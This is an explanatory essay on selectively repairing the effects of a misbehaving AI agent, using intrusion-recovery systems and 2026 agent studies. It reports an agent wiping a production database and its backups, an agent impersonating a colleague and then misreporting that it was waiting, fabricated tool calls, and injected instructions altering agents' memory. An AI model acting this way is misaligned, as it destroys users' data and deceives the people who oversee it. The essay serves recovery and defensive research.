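# Selective repair after an AI agent misbehaves: undoing its harmful actions while keeping later human work

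## How selective repair works on an ordinary computer, and what an agent changes

Selective repair undoes damage on a computer without undoing everything that came after it. It grew out of security research on intrusion recovery, which means cleaning up a machine after an attacker has been inside. The repair software keeps a detailed history while the computer runs normally. When someone discovers an attack, the software removes the attacker's actions from that history, identifies what they affected, and re-runs only the legitimate work that depended on them. If all goes well, the machine ends up in the state it would have reached without the attack.

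The same problem now comes up with AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, by editing files, querying databases, calling web services and sending messages. A tool call is a request the agent makes to a program or service, together with its arguments and result. The model works from its context, the text it receives at a given step, which contains the user's instructions and the earlier tool calls. Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes they save in one session and read in another. An agent can do harm because it misread its task or because someone planted instructions in a document it opened. By the time anyone notices, colleagues and other agents may have built on the result.

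### What a restore throws away

The usual remedy is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state at one moment. This removes the damage, but it also removes all the work people have done since the checkpoint.

In 2011, the administrators of kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel, noticed a break-in 17 days after it happened. According to *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014), they needed more than a month to get the site back online. Although they were skilled security professionals, their only option was to re-install every suspect server and load the latest backup from before the attack, which lost all the data saved since that backup.

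An agent caused a similar loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes back-office software for car-rental firms. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and wiped the production database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The company resumed operations from a three-month-old backup, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, and recovered the missing data two days later, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database — Then Apologized*.

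In *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) measured how many legitimate file changes a restore would discard even with a good backup. They staged six incidents on a test server, four attacks and two administrators' mistakes, while simulated users browsed and edited a photo album. A restore one day after the incident would have discarded between 633 and 1,877 legitimate changes, depending on the scenario, and a restore after a week between 2,557 and 5,338. The incidents themselves required between 3 and 739 repairs each. This was the best case for a restore, since they assumed a snapshot taken immediately before the incident, and real backups are usually older.

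Most recent software for running agents that offers undo still works this way. *AgentRewind* (2026) and *Planarian* (2026) both return to a chosen earlier point. *AgentRewind* restores the agent's context and its working environment together, while *Planarian* restores local files and runs offsetting actions for changes made on remote services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any sort in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

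### An invented example

In this invented example, a company keeps its customers in a shared sheet, one row per customer, with columns that include phone number and discount. An agent wrongly raises the discount from 10% to 30% in 40 rows. Afterwards, a colleague corrects the phone numbers in 5 of those rows. In 3 others, the colleague sees the 30% discount, finds it too generous, and negotiates the customer down to 25%. A second agent reads the sheet and emails quotes to 12 customers. Meanwhile, the first agent saves the note "standard discount is 30%" in its memory.

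| What happened | If the company restores the sheet's earlier copy | What the company would want |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sets 40 discounts to 30% | All 40 return to 10% | 10% in the 37 rows where nobody has changed the discount since |
| Colleague corrects 5 phone numbers | The old, wrong numbers come back | The corrections stay |
| Colleague negotiates 3 discounts down to 25% | The sheet shows 10%; the agreements vanish from it | Someone who knows the customers decides |
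| Second agent emails 12 quotes | The emails stay in the customers' inboxes | A correction to every customer who got a wrong price |
| First agent saves the note | The note stays in its memory | The note goes, and someone checks whatever relied on it |

The agent's bulk edit is the root action, meaning the earliest action that the repair treats as if it had never happened. Its direct effects are the 40 changed cells. Its indirect effects are whatever later steps did differently because they used those cells: the quotes, the note, and the three negotiations.

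The phone numbers are easy to repair because the colleague's corrections, though in the same rows as the agent's mistake, are unrelated to it. The three discounts are harder. The colleague would never have opened a negotiation that ended at 25% if the cell had contained 10%, but a customer may now hold a promise of 25%. This is a conflict, which means that a later legitimate change and the removal of a bad one cannot both go through automatically.

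An experiment on agents found the same difference. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model modify an agent's set-up, such as its settings or tools, let another change follow, and then tried to undo only the first. Restoring just the parts that the first change had touched worked in all 300 cases when the later change was in a different part of the set-up, and in 159 of 300 when both changes were in the same part.

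### Recording: logs, checkpoints and the graph

The best-known system for selective repair is Retro, a Linux prototype from MIT. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes it using an imaginary attacker called Eve. Eve gains full control of a machine and deletes the last hour of the system log to hide her tracks. She adds an account for herself to the password file and installs a program that makes the machine part of a botnet. She also edits `texi2pdf`, a script that produces PDFs, so that it restarts her program every time someone uses it. Later, the administrator creates an account for a new user, Alice, who logs in and builds a document with the tampered script.

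Retro starts recording long before anyone suspects Eve. It checkpoints the file system periodically, for example once a day. Between checkpoints, a module in the kernel (the core of the operating system) logs the system calls through which programs affect one another. A system call is a program's request to the kernel to open a file, write some bytes or start another program. It is roughly comparable to an agent's tool call, but it does much less and happens much more often.

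The log and the checkpoints together make up the action history graph. Some objects in the graph hold data, such as files, and others act, such as processes (running programs). Each action belongs to the process that performed it and is linked to whatever it read and wrote. The graph is ordered by time. Retro records enough about each action to perform it again and to check whether its inputs have changed. For data that a program read from a file, Retro stores only a short fingerprint, which avoids storing the same data twice.

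Which actions look like consequences of an attack depends on how finely the graph divides files and processes. Every login on a Linux machine reads the password file. If the graph recorded only that Alice's login read a file Eve had altered, then her login, and everyone else's, would look like a consequence of the attack. So Retro describes the same event at several levels of detail. It breaks a directory down into individual file names and a process into its system calls, and in some cases into calls to particular functions. When Alice logs in, for instance, the login program calls a function that searches the whole password file but returns only her entry, which Eve never changed.

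The customer sheet needs the same treatment. The system should record changes to individual cells, so that it can undo the agent's discounts and keep the colleague's phone numbers. If it records only that the colleague edited the sheet after the agent did, it will treat the phone numbers as dependent on the discounts.

### Repair: cut out the cause, then move forward

The administrator starts a repair by tracing the symptoms back to the point where the attacker got in, using a tool that follows the graph backwards. The administrator then reboots the machine and gives Retro the name of the offending action.

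Retro replaces that action with a no-op, an action that has no effect. An unwanted write to a file becomes a write of zero bytes. If a user accidentally started malware, Retro changes the history so that the user started `/bin/true` instead, a standard program that does nothing. If the attack came over the network, Retro deletes the content of the request, as though the attacker had never sent it. For the sheet, the equivalent would be a bulk edit that changes no rows.

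Retro then rolls back each object that the action modified to a checkpoint from before the attack, which removes Eve's line from the password file. The rollback also removes every legitimate change made since that checkpoint, which may be a day old. Retro restores those changes by repeating the recorded writes in their original order. If nothing upstream of a write has changed, Retro doesn't need to rerun the program that made it.

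From here the repair moves forward through time in a loop:

1. Among all the actions that read or wrote an object under repair, Retro picks the earliest one it has not yet dealt with.
2. It compares the action's inputs now with its inputs then. If they are equivalent, and nothing the action wrote needs rebuilding, Retro skips it.
3. Otherwise Retro takes the process and the objects involved back to checkpoints from before that moment, and runs the action again on the corrected inputs.
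4. Whatever the re-run action touches joins the set of objects under repair, and the loop continues until no actions remain.

This is selective re-execution, and the comparison in the second step makes it selective. In Eve's case, the command that created Alice's account had read a password file containing Eve's line. That input has changed, so Retro runs the command again. Alice's login read the same file, but the function that looks her up returns the same entry as before, so Retro leaves the rest of the login alone. Retro could not have repeated the login, because the other half of the connection was Alice's own computer and a new connection would use new encryption keys.

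Re-running the account command exposed a problem that also matters for agents. Linux gives each new user a number. With Eve's account gone, the command worked correctly but gave Alice a different number than before. All her files and processes depended on the old number, so Retro would have had to re-run her entire session. Kim and colleagues fixed this by having the re-run try Alice's original number first.

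Retro avoids repeating work when it repairs the effects of the tampered script. It re-runs every process that used the script, now with the clean version, and compares each system call with the recorded ones. The calls that start the typesetting programs match exactly, so Retro keeps those programs' old results and doesn't run them again. The clean script doesn't make the call that started Eve's bot, so Retro turns the recorded call into a no-op, which undoes everything the bot did. The administrator has to name only one action because nothing in the repaired history causes Eve's later ones.

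### Effects that Retro cannot take back

Repairing the disk can't undo some effects. If Alice listed a directory while Eve's files were in it, she has already seen their names. Retro works out what her screen would have shown otherwise and emails her the difference. This is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an effect that can't be undone.

When network traffic would now be different, Retro stops and gives the administrator a choice. The administrator can ignore the difference, which is right when the connection belonged to the attacker. The administrator can also have Retro send the new version and wait for a reply, which is safe for lookups that can be repeated without harm, or have someone redo the exchange by hand. Retro also stops at conflicts, for instance when Eve and a legitimate user both changed the same line of the password file.

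The same procedure would repair much of the customer sheet. It would turn the bulk edit into a no-op, returning the cells to 10%, and reapply the five phone corrections unchanged, since they never depended on a discount. The second agent had read 30%, so its inputs would differ and its work would have to run again, but that work included sending 12 emails that have already gone out.

Retro would handle the colleague's three negotiations less well, because it can re-run a process but not a person's decisions. Its closest feature is the message it sends to a user whose screen would have shown something different. The colleague would learn that those cells should have held 10% all along, and would have to decide what to do about the 25%. All this is extrapolation, because Retro tracks Linux files and processes, and someone would have to write the component that records cells in a shared online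 sheet.

Taser, which Goel and colleagues built five years before Retro, follows similar links but never re-runs a program. Anything that reads tainted data becomes tainted, and Taser discards whatever changes it makes from then on. Applied strictly, this rule discards legitimate work whose only connection to the attacker is a shared file. When the administrator loosens the rule by exempting certain files or kinds of link, Taser misses parts of the attack. On the six scenarios from Taser's own evaluation, Kim and colleagues found that no single Taser policy avoided both errors in every scenario, whereas Retro made neither.

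### What the tests showed

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten scenarios. Two were real attacks on a server that they ran for three weeks, which let anyone log in as administrator with any password. They chose the two intruders who had damaged it in the most interesting ways. They designed two more attacks, including Eve's, to be hard for Retro. The other six scenarios came from Taser.

Retro repaired the damage in all ten. By the authors' count, six scenarios needed no input from a user, two needed someone to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work manually. (Their scenario-by-scenario results actually come to five, three and two. The difference is a single confirmation.)

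The check for equivalent inputs greatly reduced the work of repairing one of the real attacks, in which the intruder had changed the administrator's password. Retro had to deal with only 1 process, 2 function calls and 4 files. Without the check, it had to deal with 430 processes, 20 function calls and 274 files, because almost everything on the machine had some connection to the password file.

In the worst case, attackers replaced the login program with a corrupted version. It let users in as usual, so nobody noticed, but every later login session passed through it. The check did not reduce the work, and Retro had to process 530 processes and 303 files with or without it. Retro could not re-run the users' own computers, so it asked the administrator to redo each session by hand, making three such requests in the experiment. The paper acknowledges that this would not be practical on a real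 system, where the administrator might have to audit the affected files instead. For agents, this is the most worrying of the ten results, because once a bad item enters an agent's context, any later step may depend on it.

Recording the history needed for repair slowed programs down by 35% to 127% in Retro and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. The low figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, under the load of the last half hour before a deadline, and the high ones from deliberately extreme workloads, such as compiling the Linux kernel repeatedly or serving small web pages as fast as possible. Using a spare processor core for the logging reduced the slowdown to almost nothing for the conference site and to between 18% and 33% for the extreme workloads. Disk space limits how far back a repair can reach. A two-terabyte disk could hold about a year of logs for the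 conference site, but only two weeks at the heaviest rate.

The repair was quick when the damage was small. Removing one bad line from a log file that a legitimate program had later modified took 0.3 seconds. Undoing the same attack in a history 10,000 times as large took 4.7 seconds.

These results are good, but they come from the developers' tests of their own prototype on a single machine. The real and specially designed attacks left little legitimate work to save: the administrator logs in and adds Alice, who logs in, edits a document and builds it. None of the ten scenarios involved several people editing the same records for weeks, which is closer to the work that would need saving after an agent misbehaved in an office.

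### Four assumptions, and how an agent strains them

According to Kim, the method works in well-contained environments, where the record captures every dependency and the actions are "faithfully replayable". It is a poor fit where users interact with the system a great deal, as in web applications, or where much of what matters happens on other machines, as in distributed web services. One successor, Warp, addresses the first problem by extending the recording into the user's browser. Another, Aire, addresses the second by letting web services pass repairs on to one another, provided that each service runs Aire or offers the interfaces Aire needs. An agent that works in shared documents and sends email has both problems.

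Beyond this question of fit, Retro rests on four assumptions.

Selective repair requires someone to identify the intrusion point. An outside attacker usually leaves a connection or a strange program to find. An agent makes its harmful tool call from the same account as its useful ones, perhaps seconds apart, so only the content of the call shows that it is harmful.

Detection has to be timely because Retro cannot repair an attack after deleting the relevant logs to free space. If the damage has spread through the whole system, repair means re-running most of it and having a person resolve many conflicts. An agent's persistent memory helps damage spread, because a note like "standard discount is 30%" can affect every later task in which the agent reads it.

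Selective repair requires intact logs and checkpoints. Kim and colleagues assume that attackers break in through ordinary programs and never reach the kernel, file system, checkpoints or logs, but they admit that flaws in the Linux kernel make this assumption risky. An agent may hold credentials that let it reach the backups without breaking in. At PocketOS, TechRepublic reported, an agent deleted a volume that held both the production database and the backups.

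The programs must also be re-runnable, meaning that the same inputs lead to equivalent results. A language model can respond differently to an identical context, so a re-run may produce new tool calls that don't fit what others have done since. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a rewound agent can conflict with its peers.

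## Recording what an agent did and what depended on it

Retro can repair a machine only because it started recording before the attack. A repair tool for agents would also have to start recording before the misbehavior, but it would need to record different things. An agent's next step depends on the text in its context, and much of what it changes is in online services, which a log of local system calls does not capture.

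### What the log must contain

Recommendations for agent logs are mostly written for audits, which reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends recording inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning. Repair requires nearly all of this information, plus enough saved state to restore what the agent changed.

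| What to record | Why repair needs it | In the customer sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Each full request to the model, and its reply | To check whether the step's input changes once the root action is gone. If it doesn't, the old reply can stand | The second agent's context, with the 30% cells in it, and the quotes it wrote |
| Tool arguments and results | The arguments show what to reverse, and the results are inputs to later steps | Which 40 rows the bulk edit changed |
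| State before each change | It is the value to put back | 10% |
| State after each change | To see whether anyone has changed the value since | 37 cells still contain 30%, and 3 contain 25% |
| Who acted, and at whose request | To separate the agent's actions from people's | The agent may have worked under the colleague's own account |
| Versions of the model and tools | To re-run a step under the original conditions, or at least know that they have changed | The quoting agent may run on a newer model by the time of the repair |

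A log can list every action and still lack the details needed for repair. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call logged without its query or the data it returned, and counts it as covered but not recoverable. An entry like "sheet updated, success" would have the same defect, because it doesn't show which rows changed. The paper also finds that logs often leave out retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. A missing handoff could make a repair fail. If a manager agent told a worker agent to raise the discounts, and the log contains only the worker's edit, removing that edit leaves the instruction in place, and a re-run may produce the edit again.

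It is easy to record only part of the model's input, because the runtime (the program that runs the agent) assembles it at each step from instructions, earlier messages and tool definitions. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that saves each request just before sending it, including the settings and the full tool definitions. Each saved request gets an identifier computed from its content, so a repair tool could compare identifiers to check whether a corrected request differs from the original. *L3M* (2026) describes a design in which the runtime computes the model's entire input from the log alone. A repair tool could then, in principle, remove one entry and work out what the model would have received without it.

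The model version matters because recorded replies are evidence only about the model that wrote them. *agent-risk* (2026) presents a method for judging from old logs whether a change to an agent is acceptable. When the change was a new model release, replaying the logs settled none of 99 episodes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a logging standard still in development, has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered. The two can differ, for instance when a general model name points to a particular dated version. The conventions make recording the text of instructions and messages optional, so a company that keeps the defaults can learn which model replied and how long the reply was, but not what text the model received.

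The runtime also has to save the old state before every change, since nobody knows in advance which change will turn out to be harmful. *Parallax* (2026) takes this idea from database transaction logs. If a user or a monitoring alert later flags an action as harmful, the system can restore the earlier state, provided it controls that state.

Even a careful log can have gaps. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a spreadsheet agent called SheetCopilot that updates its record after each successful operation. If such a program crashes between the operation and the update, the log will be missing a change to the sheet. *L3M* acknowledges the same weakness in its own design, and leaves the tool's provider to reconcile the log with what the tool did or make the call safe to repeat. In *AgentEvolver*'s default interactive mode, the agent can keep working when recording fails. That suits a user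 who wants the task finished, but a later repair cannot trace the unrecorded steps.

### Too many links, or too few

Even a complete log leaves the harder problem of working out which later steps depended on the bad edit. Retro could check whether Alice's login depended on it by comparing what a function had returned during the login with what it returned after the repair. But a language model takes in its whole context at once, and no readable code shows which parts it used.

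Information-flow control, a security method that labels data by where it came from, has the same problem. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a system can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this rule sound, meaning it misses no influence, but possibly too conservative.

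Suppose the second agent emails its 12 quotes, then books a meeting room and corrects a delivery schedule in the same session. Because the 30% discounts are still in its context, a cautious graph marks the booking and the schedule as affected, along with the work of anyone who later used the schedule. Repair would then mean re-running all this or asking people about it, although the discounts did not affect any of it. If the session is long enough, selective repair would redo almost as much work as a restore would discard.

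The company could instead have the agent declare which records each action relied on, and link only those. The agent would list the discount cells for the 12 quotes, so the repair would find them. But suppose the agent also left four customers out of a spring promotion because their discounts already looked generous. For the promotion emails it did send, it would list the promotion text and the recipients' addresses. The four emails it never sent would have no links to the discounts, so the repair would not reconsider the decision to leave those customers out.

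*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms and missed influences in 400 purpose-built scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, content from an untrusted source reached or influenced a later action, and in the other 200 it didn't. A tracker that relies mainly on labelled paths between tools raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real influences. NeuroTaint, the paper's own tool, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13. It looks for the source's content in the later action, either word for word or with similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained something neutral.

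The improvement is large, but NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark themselves. The older tracker flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, so part of the gap may come from a poor fit with particular software. NeuroTaint also examines only actions the agent took, so it would not find the four customers who never heard about the promotion.

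The cautious rule is usually right for a single model call with a purpose-built prompt. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such calls in open-source programs that fill gaps in a prompt with data such as a query or a document, and found that 12–14% of those inputs did not reach the output. An agent late in a long session probably carries much more unused text. Each false link can also lead to others, because the rule marks everything downstream of a wrongly marked step.

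Xu and colleagues' tool estimates which inputs a reply used from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier text. A model can attend to text that it doesn't use, and an input that gets little attention can still determine the answer. So they train the tool on labelled examples, then set its threshold to miss a chosen share of the real links between inputs and replies. When it missed about 1% of real links, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Misses also accumulate over a long task. If they were independent, the tool would keep all the links in a chain of 20 real ones only about 82% of the time.

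### Links from the runtime and the operating system

There is no settled way to obtain the links. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists dependency-aware recovery among the open challenges. The links could come from the runtime, the operating system underneath it, or the agent's own reads.

Recording an agent's actions and their dependencies takes the least extra work in the runtime, which already handles every model request and tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes logs of typed events, such as retrievals, memory writes and messages between agents, and graphs that link these events by dependency instead of listing them in order. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the runtime records such links as it runs, connecting a model call to the tool it triggered and the resource involved. The paper states that these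 links show how steps are connected and don't establish that the content of one step caused another.

*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) derives links between events from the runtime's log, using fixed rules and no model to judge relevance. The rules connect each tool call with its result, calls that the agent issued together, a result containing an identifier with a later call that uses it, and a write to a stored item with a later read of that item. For example, if an agent saved a note at step 6 and read it at step 24, the two steps would be directly connected. In 360 runs of agents doing office tasks, the median distance between untrusted text and a later sensitive action, such as sending an email, was 23 steps when counted in the order of events and 12 when the path could also follow the links.

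For repair, this means that distance in the transcript is a poor guide to where the damage spread. But a link shows only where damage may have spread. In the two models that often followed planted instructions, the size of the shortcut did not predict whether the attack succeeded, and Hossain and Haldar call their links candidate pathways. On the customer sheet, their rules would connect the note "standard discount is 30%" to every task in which an agent read it, but would not show whether the note changed anything in those tasks.

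A runtime's log also has a blind spot. An agent can start a script that changes 20 files, and the log will contain a single tool call. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, avoid this by monitoring from the operating system, using a Linux facility called eBPF that runs small programs inside the kernel. AgentSight captures the agent's decrypted traffic with its model, along with the system activity of the agent and every process it starts. It then matches model replies to system events using three clues:

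- the process descends from the agent's own process
- the event comes within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply
- a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the system call

AgentSight's monitoring slowed the agent down by 2.9% on average across three coding tasks. Retro's overhead is far higher, but Retro also saves the data needed to restore old files and re-run programs, which AgentSight does not do.

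Operating-system records are better at showing who changed what than why. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, examined 21 runs in which outside content had led an agent to change its own stored memory, instructions or settings. The records identified the changed item and the agent as its writer in all 21 runs, but in 8 of them the content had arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no file read to link to the change. Changes to the customer sheet would be even harder to trace, because a changed cell reaches the operating system as network traffic to the sheet's provider, and the colleague's edits come from another computer. A repair tool would need the sheet's own version history to trace these edits.

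### Links from what the agent read

In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) tested whether a record of an agent's reads is good enough to guide a repair. The study is about changing facts rather than agent misbehavior, but correcting a discount from 30% to 10% also changes a fact and raises the same question of which later decisions to redo.

The agent received the rules of a task and a directory of records, with field names but no values. It requested records and made a plan with about 15 decisions, such as which supplier to use, how much to spend and who had to approve it. A model then used the rules, the plan and the records the agent had read to build a graph that linked each decision to the fields it depended on. The facts then changed four times. Each time, the software followed the links from the changed fields to find decisions that might be out of date, including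 decisions that depended on other decisions. A model recomputed only those decisions. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

Retinraj ran this on 120 workflows in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation, twice each with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as Sol.

| Share of plans correct after an update | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
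| 120 workflows: recompute everything | 100% | 99.4% |
| 120 workflows: recompute what the extracted graph selects | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 120 workflows: recompute what a graph of the true dependencies selects | 100% | 98.0% |
| 60 new workflows: recompute everything | 100% | 99.6% |
| 60 new workflows: recompute what an improved extracted graph selects | 100% | 84.8% |

With the true dependencies, selective repair was nearly as accurate as recomputing everything and cost over 40% less, excluding the cost of identifying those dependencies. With the extracted graphs, it saved only 10.2% for Sol and 3.0% for Luna, and it left many plans wrong.

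Although Sol was the stronger model, its graphs contained only 82.4% of the true dependencies, compared with 94.9% for Luna's. Almost none of the links in either model's graphs were false. Sol's first plans were all correct, but it read 92.6% of the relevant records while Luna read 99.9%, and an agent that reads only what it needs leaves a less complete trace for repair.

The traces omitted alternatives that the agent never looked at. If supplier A qualifies, the agent has no reason to read about suppliers B and C, so when A later drops out, the graph lacks the fields needed to choose a replacement. The traces also omitted information that determines which value applies. For example, when several services compete for the same capacity, their order determines whose demand comes first. A graph that leaves out the order won't flag the allocation when the order changes.

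The customer sheet could have the same problem. Suppose it has a column of loyalty offers, and each customer gets the larger of the offer and the standard discount. An agent that sees a 30% discount may not read a customer's 15% offer. After the repair lowers the discount to 10%, the customer should get the offer, but the trace contains no link to it because the agent never read it.

Retro doesn't have this problem in the same form, because a program that runs again opens whatever files it needs. In Retinraj's main test, the repairing model received only the fields in the graph and could not request more. When Retinraj supplied all the current facts but still recomputed only the selected decisions, Sol's accuracy on a subset of 30 workflows rose from 70.8% to 100%. Luna's barely changed, from 88.3% to 89.2%. An agent that could read records again during the repair might do as well as Sol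 did with all the current facts, but Retinraj did not test that.

On the same subset, Retinraj also damaged the graphs deliberately. With about 30% of the links missing, neither model produced a correct plan. When the software followed only direct links, and ignored decisions that depended on other decisions, accuracy fell to 9.2% for both. Adding false links barely reduced accuracy, but it raised the number of decisions to recompute from between five and six to about nine. A repair tool should therefore include uncertain links, because a missing link leaves a wrong result in place, while an extra one adds some computing if steps can be redone easily and without harm.

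For the improved graph in the last row of the table, the model that built the graph also received the directory of all records and fields, still without the unread values, so it could include alternatives that the agent had passed over. On 60 new workflows, Sol matched full recomputation at 100%, with costs 4.0% lower. Luna reached only 84.8% and saved 1.4%. Retinraj calculates that even Sol's perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. The workflows had explicit rules and one right answer for each decision, and no step acted on the outside world. Graphs of ordinary office work would probably be worse, because the reasons for a decision are often unwritten.

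### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

None of these records help if the agent can alter or delete them, as the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups. Even without hostile intent, an agent assigned to free disk space might remove old snapshots because they are large.

Chen and colleagues compared recovery copies stored under the agent's own account with copies stored under a separate, protected account. Both could reverse ordinary damage to the agent's files. When the damage included every backup the agent could reach, only the protected copies survived. In eight further tests, the protected copies restored the files exactly.

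Each successful restore in the comparison also removed a legitimate update that the experimenters had made after taking the copy. The test included exactly one such update, so the result doesn't show how much work a real restore would lose. In ordinary sessions, an average of 0.15 to 2.09 of the agent's own stored items changed, depending on the type of work. The experimenters did not test selective repair, which would try to keep those changes.

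Something other than the agent therefore has to write the log and the saved versions, using an account whose credentials the agent doesn't hold. The agent's tool calls can cause a new version to be saved, but they must not be able to change or delete an old one.

The log also needs protection against undetected edits. Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels. The lowest level is logs that anyone with access can change unnoticed. The next is append-only logs, which don't allow deletion or reordering, followed by hash-chained logs, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain from there on. The highest level is signed logs, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced them. In their test, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible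 compared with the time a model takes to reply.

Tamper-evident records can't replace saved copies. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which comes from the company that makes the product of the same name, describes hash-chained records that contain fingerprints of the requested action and the system's state, along with the version of the policy that applied. A fingerprint can confirm that an old copy of the customer sheet is genuine, but nobody can recover the 10% from the fingerprint alone.

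Full copies create a privacy problem, because a quoting agent's log would contain customers' names, prices and correspondence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping action records "minimal enough for privacy" and limiting access by role. Limiting access doesn't hinder a repair, but leaving out content might, since the company can't know in advance which fields a repair will need.

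## Deciding which agent actions were bad

Even with a complete, well-protected log, someone must decide which actions a repair should remove. Retro leaves that decision to the administrator, and in studies of repairing an agent's memory, the experimenters have usually identified the root already. After a break-in, an administrator can remove everything the attacker did, but an agent had permission for every call it made and may have done an hour of useful work on either side of the harmful step.

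*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Administrators can rename accounts, so an access check would have allowed the rename. Only someone who knew the task could tell that the rename was not part of it.

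People also mean different things by a bad action. It can be harmful, such as a deletion that destroys records others need. It can be unauthorised, because it broke a rule or went beyond the task, even if no harm followed. It can be mistaken, because the agent got a fact or the request wrong. Or it can be merely unwanted, such as when a sales manager asks for 30% discounts, gets them, and regrets it a week later. The right repair depends on which kind it was. If the manager did ask for the discounts, the quotes sent that week were correct, and the company only needs a new price from today. If the agent applied the discounts by mistake, the quotes were wrong from the start.

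*CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system in production, judges an agent against the policy it had when the failure occurred, so a later policy change does not turn correct work into an error.

### Four causes and their root actions

So far, we have treated the bulk edit as the root action on the customer sheet. The right choice of root action depends on why the agent set 40 discounts to 30%.

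| Why the agent made the edit | Root action | What happens if the repair removes only the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions: a supplier's document contained hidden text telling agents to give 30% | The arrival of that text in the company's files or the agent's context | The text stays, and the next agent to open the document may obey it |
| Misread request: the manager asked who would qualify for 30%, and the agent applied it | The model's reply in which it decided to apply the discount | The decision stays in the context, so a re-run may repeat the edit |
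| Fabricated fact: the agent stated that company policy was 30% without looking it up | The reply in which the claim first appears | The claim survives in notes and in messages to other agents |
| Faulty instruction: the manager typed 30 but meant 13 | The manager's message | The sheet returns to 10%, which the manager didn't want either |

The repair can delete planted instructions and keep the rest of the document, following Retro's treatment of a network attack. If the manager's own instruction was faulty, the repair has to substitute the corrected message and re-run from there, because the manager did want a change and a no-op would discard the request.

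A faulty instruction can be hard to tell from a misread one, especially when one agent instructs another. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that would also work for instructions from people. If the instruction already contained the decisive error and the recipient carried it out, the instruction is the root cause. The recipient's step is the root cause only if it introduced an error that wasn't in the instruction.

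*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, gives a rough idea of how common each cause is. In 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, 42% of the errors began as a wrong decision made with adequate information and 26% as a fabrication. In some of the fabrications, the agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as a file path named `path_to_local_copy`, and the tool returned a success message. Another 11% of the errors began with a misread or ignored observation, 8% were coordination faults, such as a manager agent giving its team a garbled or substituted task, and only 4% began with a brief that was defective from the start. None of the study's categories covers planted instructions, so the figures describe ordinary failures, not attacks.

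### Who can judge

The people affected by a result should judge whether it was wanted. A colleague who knows the customers can quickly see that 30% is too generous. GoEx, a research runtime for agents, relies on this judgment by having a person review an action's outcome and then keep or undo it. But people can only report what they notice. Nobody would complain that the second agent left the four customers out of the spring promotion, because those customers don't know there was one. People may also blame the wrong step. Someone who receives a bad quote will suspect the quoting agent, although it read the sheet correctly.

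Checking actions against a written policy catches some errors before anyone complains. A rule such as "no discount above 15% without a manager's approval" would flag the bulk edit immediately. Policy checks can also find problems in runs that seemed to end well. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 got full marks on an automatic test but a model acting as judge found a breach of procedure. The judge was right in 30 of them. In some of these runs, the agent had offered compensation that the policy did not allow or had misstated the cancellation rules. A company might well want to repair those, because the agent made a false promise to a customer.

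Many breaches of an agent's instructions need no repair. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks an agent's runs against its written instructions. In runs with a perfect score, AgentPex found 449 cases in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using a calculator tool as required. Undoing these steps would discard correct work for no benefit. Checking runs against instructions also misses mistakes that break no rule, such as giving a 12% discount to the wrong customer.

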